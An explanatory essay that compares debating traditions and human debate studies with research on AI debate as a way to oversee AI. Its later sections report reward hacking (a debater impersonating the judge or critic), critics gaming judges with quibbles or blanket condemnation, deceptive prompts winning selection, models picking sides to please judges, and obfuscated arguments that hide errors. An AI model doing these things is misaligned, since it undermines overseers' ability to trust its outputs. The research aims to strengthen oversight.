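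These results are consistent with the idea that debate trains concentration. But van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that the theta waves could reflect effort or fatigue, and that experienced monks have also lived in a monastery for longer. The two groups may also have differed from the start, if monks who concentrate well are more likely to stay. Following the same monks for years would address that last problem. None of the recordings shows whether the monks reasoned better or whether the conclusions they agreed on were true.

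### The quarrel over switching sides

In American school and college debating, teams commonly argue both for and against the same resolution over a season. In 1954, the national college topic was whether the United States should diplomatically recognise the communist government of China. The military and naval academies and the teachers' colleges of Nebraska refused to argue for recognition.

Richard Murphy, a speech teacher, generalised the objection in *The Ethics of Debating Both Sides* (1957). He thought that a debate is a public speech and that a public speaker should believe what he says, so students should study both sides, make up their minds, and then defend only the side they believe. Nicholas Cripe replied in the same year that tournament debating is an educational exercise and deceives nobody, because everyone knows that the speakers did not choose their side.

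Cripe's reply resembles the rule in the *Theaetetus* that contests are fair if people know they are in one. It answers the charge of lying, but not the worry that a student who gets used to speaking without conviction will go on doing so when the audience doesn't know it. If debaters choose their sides, as Murphy proposes, one side may go undefended.

Ronald Greene and Darrin Hicks returned to the quarrel in *Lost Convictions* (2005). They argue that the defenders of switching sides shifted the object of a student's conviction from a position on China to free and open debate itself. Greene and Hicks connect this with the Cold War, when Americans presented free speech as a mark of their superiority over communism, and see switch-side debating as a technique for producing a particular kind of liberal citizen.

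This is a good argument that the exercise is not neutral, since a student who believes that some question should not be open has to treat it as open in order to compete. But Greene and Hicks offer a history of the practice and do not measure its effects, and a practice that suited the Cold War may still teach people to reason well. Murphy worried about students arguing for positions they did not hold, and there is now experimental evidence that their convictions tend to move towards the positions they argue for.

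### A coin toss changes beliefs

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. A random draw decided who argued for a motion and who argued against it. The debaters then had fifteen minutes to prepare and about an hour to debate. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, at the start of the tournament and before and after each debate.

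Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements that would help one side were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the other debates in the round, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

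At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two groups' beliefs about the facts were the same. The gaps that opened between the two sides afterwards were as follows:

| Measure | Gap after preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in one's side, online tournaments only (points out of 100) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
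| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The first gap in donations and the changes between the two columns could easily be due to chance. The effects on beliefs and confidence after preparation are less likely to be due to chance, but they are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average effect across the three measures is only about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. If both sides moved equally, an average debater's belief in a helpful fact shifted by about three and a half points.

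Hearing the other side did not clearly undo the effect. Debaters in the online tournaments had listened to their opponents, since the number of opposing arguments they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Yet 80% of the gap in factual beliefs that remained after the debates persisted at the end of these tournaments, although most of those debates had taken place the day before. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference either. Experienced adjudicators predicted the effect, and overestimated it for factual beliefs, so ignorance of the danger cannot fully explain it.

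This is partly because people look harder for arguments on their own side. During preparation, debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their side than against it. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs.

Because the sides were assigned at random, the differences between them must come from the assignment or from chance, not from the debaters' earlier opinions. This makes the experiment much better evidence about the effect of taking a side than a comparison of people who chose their sides. A judge should therefore give little weight to a debater's sincerity, since someone who took up a position fifteen minutes ago may already believe it a little more without having learned anything that favours it.

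The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of years of practice. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of 4.1 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10.0 for the rest. Cicero might have hoped for this result, but the experiment did not assign experience at random, and people who are hard to sway may be more likely to keep debating. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups.

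One result does support the defenders of switching sides. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined than others to believe facts that supported it, but afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their side, and many people in these debates were arguing against their own politics.

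Debaters in these tournaments argued only one side of each motion, whereas Antiphon's students and American policy debaters argued both. Arguing the second side might cancel the bias from arguing the first, or it might leave debaters favoring whichever side they argued last, as Cato could have feared after hearing Carneades. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some debaters to argue both sides of a motion and others to argue one side twice, then compare their beliefs with those of people who only listened.

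### Debate and critical thinking

Even if taking a side distorts a debater's beliefs about the question being debated, training may make her better at assessing arguments in general. A research synthesis of several kinds of communication training found that training correlated with critical thinking at 0.18 in studies that followed people over time and 0.20 in studies that compared different people at one time. Competitive speech and debate had the largest effect.

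The synthesis also expresses this as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which sounds much larger than it is. The figure appears to come from a way of presenting correlations that imagines two equal groups and sets the overall success rate at 50%. A correlation of 0.18 then means that 59% of the trained group and 41% of the untrained group succeed, and 59 is 44% more than 41. In standard deviations, the same correlation is a difference of about 0.37. That is close to what other kinds of teaching achieve. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports results from a large meta-analysis of critical thinking instruction in general:

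| Study design | Average effect (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after | 0.39 | 363 |
| Comparison group without random assignment | 0.33 | 361 |
| Random assignment | 0.30 | 128 |

The best-controlled studies find the smallest effects. Simple before-and-after tests are unreliable partly because students improve anyway. Huber and Kuncel (2015), in *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, found that critical thinking rises substantially over a normal college education, so a debating club that tested its members in their first and last years would see an improvement even if debating had no effect. Comparing debaters with other students has a different weakness. Beth Schueler, who studies education policy and used to debate, told Newsweek (2023) that debaters are "kind of an unusual bunch", and because students choose to join, those who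 do may already differ from those who don't.

To account for existing differences between students who join debate teams and those who don't, Schueler and Larned's *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going* compares changes in each student's scores over time. Suppose a student's score rises from 50 to 54 when she joins a debate team, while similar students who do not join go from 45 to 47. Debate's apparent effect is 7 points if we compare final scores, but only 2 if we compare the changes. The data cover Boston's public schools from 2007–08 to 2017–18, including 3,515 students who took part in the Boston Debate League, according to *Study*, a press release from the American Educational Research Association.

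Debate raised English test scores by 0.13 standard deviations, which Schueler and Larned equate to 68% of an average year's learning in ninth grade. Students with the lowest scores before joining gained the most. The improvement was mainly in analytical skills, as one would expect if the debating itself caused it. Their method controls for student traits that stay constant, such as family background, but not for changes that coincide with joining. For example, a student who starts to take school more seriously may join the team and also read more that year.

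Schueler and Larned compared debating with not debating, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from switching sides. Reading evidence, practising with a coach and speaking to an audience could explain some or all of it. Also, an English test measures whether students can analyse other people's arguments, and the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' tournaments were very good at that but still overrated the side they were randomly assigned.

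## Assigning roles and burdens in debates between AI systems

At Schwardmann and colleagues' debating competitions, a random draw decided who argued for each motion, and the debaters soon overrated whichever side they got. Anyone setting up a debate between AI systems also has to decide how to assign the sides. They must then decide whether the critic needs an answer of its own, whether a debater may concede, and who has to find the mistake in a bad argument. Each choice has a classical counterpart:

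| Designer's choice | Closest classical practice |
|---|---|
| Who picks the sides | A scholastic master told the respondent what to defend, while Aristotle's answerer chose her own thesis |
| Whether the critic needs a thesis | Both sides defend one in vāda, but only one side does in vitaṇḍā |
| Whether a debater may concede | Al-Ghazālī wanted debaters to thank whoever corrected them |
| Who must locate a mistake | A munāẓara questioner could deny one premise or attack the whole proof |

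Researchers who design AI debates take their models from outside the classical traditions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares debate to a trial, where each party tries to persuade someone who was not at the scene. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from mediation, although it also cites Frans van Eemeren, a founder of pragma-dialectics. Other researchers start from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. The resemblances in the table are therefore evidence that different people faced similar problems, but not that the old rules will work for machines.

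### Who picks the sides and who speaks last

Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four AI models each question five times and treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. Before a debate, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model which side it would defend. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might face a vindictive judge. The models often chose the side that fit the judge's outlook over the one that fit their own belief, but they rarely abandoned their belief when they were given no information about the judge.

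If both debaters do this, the judge hears only the side it already favours. Assigning opposite sides prevents this, but one system may then have to argue against its own belief. Carro and colleagues measured the effect by having four models argue both sides of each question, judged by a weaker model instructed to be objective. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated the arguments that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

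Carro and colleagues think the first result supports the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The support is weak, because the judge's own opinion may explain the result. When both debaters wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question about 84% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the debaters' beliefs usually match the judge's, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, they will win more often when they argue for those beliefs, even if they argue no better. This would also explain why the more persuasive side did not have the better-rated arguments.

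In other debates the two models took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The exception was the pairing of the strongest debater with the weakest. These two alternated who spoke first, so if the stronger one won nearly every time, the second speaker would win only about half of their debates even if the judge was biased. Locke complained that scholastic audiences also gave the victory to whoever spoke last. A designer can remove this advantage by making both debaters write each round at the same time.

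### A critic who may agree

Aristotle's questioner had to attack whatever thesis the answerer chose. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer answers a question and a critic says whether it agrees with the answer. The critic offers no answer of its own and cannot change its verdict during the debate. A weaker model then judges whether the proposer's answer is correct. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, both debaters can win or both can lose.

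The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. The judge could see the question and the answer, so the critic was not revealing hidden evidence. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer rather than an assigned one. They scored the judges out of 100 using macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also examined the judges' correct verdicts, usually in a sample, to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

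| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
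| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are unlikely to be due to chance, although the first shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions. The last two results could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones.

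Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking its word. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

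Like a debater in vitaṇḍā, this critic doesn't defend a rival answer. But it can go wrong in the two ways that the *Nyāya-sūtra* penalises, by missing a fault in a wrong answer or alleging one in a right answer. A critic that always attacked would never miss a fault, but the judge would learn nothing from the fact that it had objected.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the munāẓara dispute over the mule, later exchanges helped because the claimant could improve his proof in response to objections. In these debates, the proposer could not change its answer, so a rebuttal could only defend what the judge had already seen. Elasky and colleagues did not train models on these debates, and they leave open whether rebuttals would help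 in training.

### Letting debaters concede

In Irving and colleagues' debate about holidays, Alice would have lost if she had given up Alaska halfway through. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, let debaters change their minds. In their method, *Disagreement Resolution*, two models answer a question independently. Each then reads the other's argument, looks for the point their disagreement depends on, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer.

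Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions, all of which one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. Averaged over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges, the results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debaters must keep their answers | 49.2% |
| Two consultants argue without reading each other | 57.0% |
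| Debaters may adopt the other's answer | 62.1% |
| Always take the first answer of the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Debates in which the models were free to concede did 12.9 points better than debates with fixed sides, but the fixed-side debates were no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. The last row shows that a judge who knew only which model had the better record would have done slightly better than one who heard the two models work out their disagreement.

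The average combines pairs with different results. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, Disagreement Resolution reached 67.6% accuracy, ahead of the better model's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached only 56.5%, although Claude's first answers were right 64.4% of the time. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, switching from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%. Al-Ghazālī praised Abū Mūsā for accepting Ibn Masʿūd's correction because the correction was right, so a debater who gives way to almost any argument is not following Abū Mūsā's example.

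The judge rarely had to settle a disagreement, because the models ended up agreeing on at least 96% of the questions. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of the errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*, in which the model with the right answer gives it up. Stronger judges did slightly better with ordinary debate, at least with GPT-4o and Claude, probably because they could use the arguments on both sides.

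Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. Their mathematical argument for the method also requires the models to be *calibrated*, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. A dishonest model is probably more dangerous when debaters may concede, although Jiang and colleagues say it would threaten both methods to a similar degree. If the engineer at the well only pretended to be persuaded, the villagers would hear two experts agree, and a weak judge almost always accepts that. When sides are fixed, somebody at least has to state the other case. Aristotle's answerer also had to concede what she could not answer, but her opponent could not join her in a false conclusion.

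### A false step that nobody can find

The burden of proof matters most when an argument is too long for the judge to check and the critic has to show the judge where the mistake is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described trying Irving and colleagues' method with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no remedy for it.

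Suppose a debater gives a proof of 100 steps for a false conclusion. One step is false, but nobody can tell which. The opponent may have other evidence that the conclusion is false, but the rules require it to challenge a particular step. If it picks one at random, it will find the mistake in one debate out of 100, on average, and lose the others. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long proof in which the opponent finds no mistake, because that would reject correct proofs too.

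A computer can quickly show that some very large numbers are not prime, but no one knows a quick way to find their factors. A dishonest debater who says that such a number is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which.

A munāẓara questioner could attack the whole proof if he had evidence that it was flawed. That would work here if the judge understood the quick test, but in the cases for which people want AI debate, the opponent's evidence would often be too hard for the judge as well.

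Elasky and colleagues say that this concern does not directly apply to their debates, where the critic can reject a program without naming the bug. But if the critic cannot say where the bug is, the judge has nothing specific to check, and their own results suggest that debate helps only when judges check.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the critic of the duty to find the false step. The prover, Alice, makes the argument. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each part of it is to be true. The debate goes like this:

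1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more his estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and together.
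4. These estimates imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, with higher stakes each time.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judges it. Alice gains or loses by the same rule, with the human's verdict in place of the new estimate.

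Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents all 100 steps of the earlier false proof at once. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, and these estimates are consistent. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she picks one and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

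Like a munāẓara questioner who denies a premise, Bob can doubt a step without proving it false. But he must also say how much he doubts it, and he is penalized if Alice can show that he doubts it too much. Alice has the claimant's burden of supporting her argument, and she must also find where Bob's doubts are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend unequal roles like these for experiments, where the two debaters have usually had the same task.

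Bob can abuse his position by saying that exactly one of the 100 steps is false when all of them are true. Alice knows he is wrong, but she can gain only 0.01 by picking any step, so her reward for a true proof is almost as small as for a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of changing. When *ρ* is low, small doubts about the smaller claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

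In the 100-step proof, a doubt of 0.01 about each step was enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so *ρ* is 100. Suppose instead that 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most of them do. To deny that most do, Bob has to overturn at least 15 of the 60. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If the studies are sound, Alice can pick one and gain 0.25.

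An unstable argument fails even if it is correct, so this method suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than it suits long deductions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs directly. Even without stability, Bob can defeat a false argument, so the condition limits the method's usefulness but not its safety.

Another limit is that Bob wins on average over many questions, not necessarily on each one. He also needs more computation than Alice, and the amount in the proof rises so steeply with the number of smaller claims that she could present only a few at a time. His best estimates depend on how she plays, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise training him several times for each time they train her. Three of the six authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

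### Rejecting fragile arguments

Those three authors and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler debate, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but now she also says which of them are true. If Bob shows by calculation that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its parts, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

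If Alice says that 50 out of 99 studies support her, a single bad study would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. If she says that 60 out of 90 do and the majority claim is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number that turns out to equal *ρ*, and when *ρ* is 4, Bob's chance of continuing to pursue a lie is at least 1/4 in each round.

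Over three such rounds, Bob's chance of catching Alice in a lie is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice who knows the answers wins every time, so the designer can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. If she is lying, Bob has a more than 99% chance of catching her at least once in 300 debates. The human judges at most 300 small claims in those debates, whereas checking everything could mean judging 90³, or 729,000.

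Bob's options are like the munāẓara questioner's choice between attacking a whole proof and denying a premise. But a questioner who attacked the whole proof had to give evidence that it was flawed, while Bob only has to show that Alice's argument is fragile, so an honest Alice loses if her argument is correct but fragile.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitive debate |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob has to do | Estimate how likely each smaller claim is | Measure the argument's sensitivity, then pick a claim at random |
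| Where the guarantee applies | On average over many questions | On every question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | When Bob adapts to the way Alice plays | Whatever the other debater does |

The new method works for the same class of problems as the old one, so it doesn't help with the 100-step proof. Alice could try to hide the proof's sensitivity by dividing the proof in half, then dividing one of the halves, and so on. Each division has a sensitivity of only 2, which Bob might have to accept. But she needs seven divisions to get down to single steps, so his chance of catching a lie could be as low as 1 in 2⁷, or 1 in 128, and it would be quicker to check all 100 steps.

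Li and colleagues also prove that, for these problems, no other method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask a person for verdicts but cannot use how she reaches them. With sensitivity *ρ* in each of *d* rounds, any reliable method of this kind needs roughly *ρ*ᵈ verdicts, even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. A designer who wants to do better therefore has to relax the black-box assumption or find problems with further structure. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could inspect human judgement the way one can inspect a computer program.

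Neither paper tests its method on real AI systems. Both proofs also assume that the human judges the last small claim correctly. If the human wrongly accepts a certain kind of bad study, Alice can build her case from such studies, and Bob gains nothing by picking one for the human to check.

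## Choosing judges and rewards for debates between AI systems

Brown-Cohen, Li and their colleagues assume the human judge is accurate, but other researchers have measured how well people and AI models judge debates, and what AI debaters learn when they are rewarded only for winning. According to Carro and colleagues, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges who could not see the text under discussion, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

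### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments in which 507 people and eight AI models judged debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the false one was that the policy only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

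| Judge | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues divided the 507 people among five experiments, so the main result depends on far fewer. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 chose correctly before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing. People who guess and are unlucky the first time tend to do better when they guess again, so part of the rise might have happened without a debate. The debate group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. A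 control group that answered twice without a debate would show how much of the gain came from the debate.

The AI judges started with much higher scores, probably because they had seen the facts in training, so most of them had less to learn. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a belief about each topic, and half of these beliefs were true. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% but left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. These mixed results fit those of Elasky and colleagues, who found that the critic's advantage over the judge, rather than the judge's general ability, predicted whether debate would help.

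A judge's confidence also helps predict whether the verdict is correct. Of the people who saw a debate, 61% chose correctly afterwards. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct. An organiser could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the other questions to somebody else. This would be risky after consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

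### What rhetoric does to a verdict

Carro and colleagues always had one debater defend a false statement but did not test particular styles of argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They showed each of 369 people one debate about a detective story the person had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's later speeches used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an attempt to lock in the judge's first impression.

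On average, the tricks raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest was for length, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who preferred them was not necessarily fooled.

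Liu and colleagues also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they regenerated any that failed until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations selected because they worked, not the average effect of jargon or length. The result is still relevant to AI debate, because a system in training also tries many speeches and repeats the ones that work.

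People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

The 88 people who could say afterwards which side had used a trick had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a trick may protect a judge, but Liu and colleagues asked about tricks only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to suspect the side they have just rejected.

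These findings are compatible with Carro and colleagues' result, because debate can improve people's judgement and still leave it open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks and did not test whether debate helps. Suppose a judge is right 57.6% of the time when both sides argue plainly. If the dishonest side alone uses tricks that lower the judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, the judge will be right only 49% of the time, and a debater will no longer gain by defending the truth. The two figures come from different tasks, so this example only illustrates how small the honest side's advantage may be.

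### Panels of judges

If a single judge is only slightly better than chance, an organiser might ask several. Carro and colleagues combined judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this gain came from the debate, because individual judges were right 61% of the time afterwards, and weighted voting added about four points. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

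Panels of AI judges gained less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted voting raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be due to chance, and with seven copies accuracy fell slightly. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5%, so outnumbered judges often abandoned correct answers. The rabbis had junior judges speak first in capital cases to reduce this pressure, and counting votes cast separately removes it.

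In panels of seven judges that mixed different AI models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personas, so either the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the gain.

Adding more copies of the same model to a jury helps little because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between AI jurors' errors, where 0 means the jurors err independently and 1 means they always err together. On one set of questions, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries made up of copies of a single Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 for MiniMax juries.

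Suppose each of five jurors is right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the majority will be right only 71% of the time, according to a formula that Yang and colleagues found to match real juries. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent voters would, so an organiser should measure the correlation instead of assuming that models from different families err independently.

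### Rewarding debaters for winning

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their debaters to win, unlike Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they found that judges became four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade a judge produced no such gain.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared rewarding a debater for winning with rewarding two debaters together for leading the judge to the right answer. The debaters argued about a text that the judge could not see. The researchers left the AI models unchanged and improved the debaters' instructions. In each of 20 generations, they kept the half of the instructions that earned more reward and had a model write variations on them.

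The instructions selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for accuracy, and the gap between their results on training and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller. This is some evidence that rewarding persuasion need not reduce accuracy. But in one run, instructions to argue rationally led early, and instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two generations. A longer run might have shown whether deception would keep winning and how it would affect the judge.

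Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, changed the debaters themselves. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on competition-style mathematics problems, as follows:

1. The generator, Alice, solves a problem.
2. The critic, Bob, reads her solution and argues against it. He is the same model with different instructions.
3. A weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

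Alice and Bob both learn to increase their rewards during training, while the judge is *frozen*, meaning it does not learn. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but in debate training they used it only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her directly on the answer key.

| Alice's reward comes from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
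| The judge, after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic, Bob, closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Bob's effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because on a question without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

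The comparison is not quite even, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay judge hacking, and training Alice alone at the same slow pace would help check this.

A second experiment gives some evidence that the arguments themselves mattered. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Adding a critic then made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and a rebuttal from Alice improved them further. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues found a similar benefit without training any models. When they picked the program the judge rated highest out of up to 20, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed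 this effect, though they tested only ten problems.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob's own behaviour was less encouraging. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He found genuine gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real. When Kenton and colleagues gave him instructions that matched his reward, he ended up behaving the same way.

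In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed, in a post about the same research, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. However, a limit doesn't fix the underlying cause, and it may stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

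In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on mathematics problems. Their critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. A critic with two turns would first call the solution correct, then call it incorrect when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with a weak judge it rose further than without a critic. Wells and colleagues show only one run of each arrangement, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

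A proposer can learn from such a bad judge because its training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 20% and 5%. Correct solutions still receive more reward on average, so training still favors them, although the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would now reject four out of five correct solutions.

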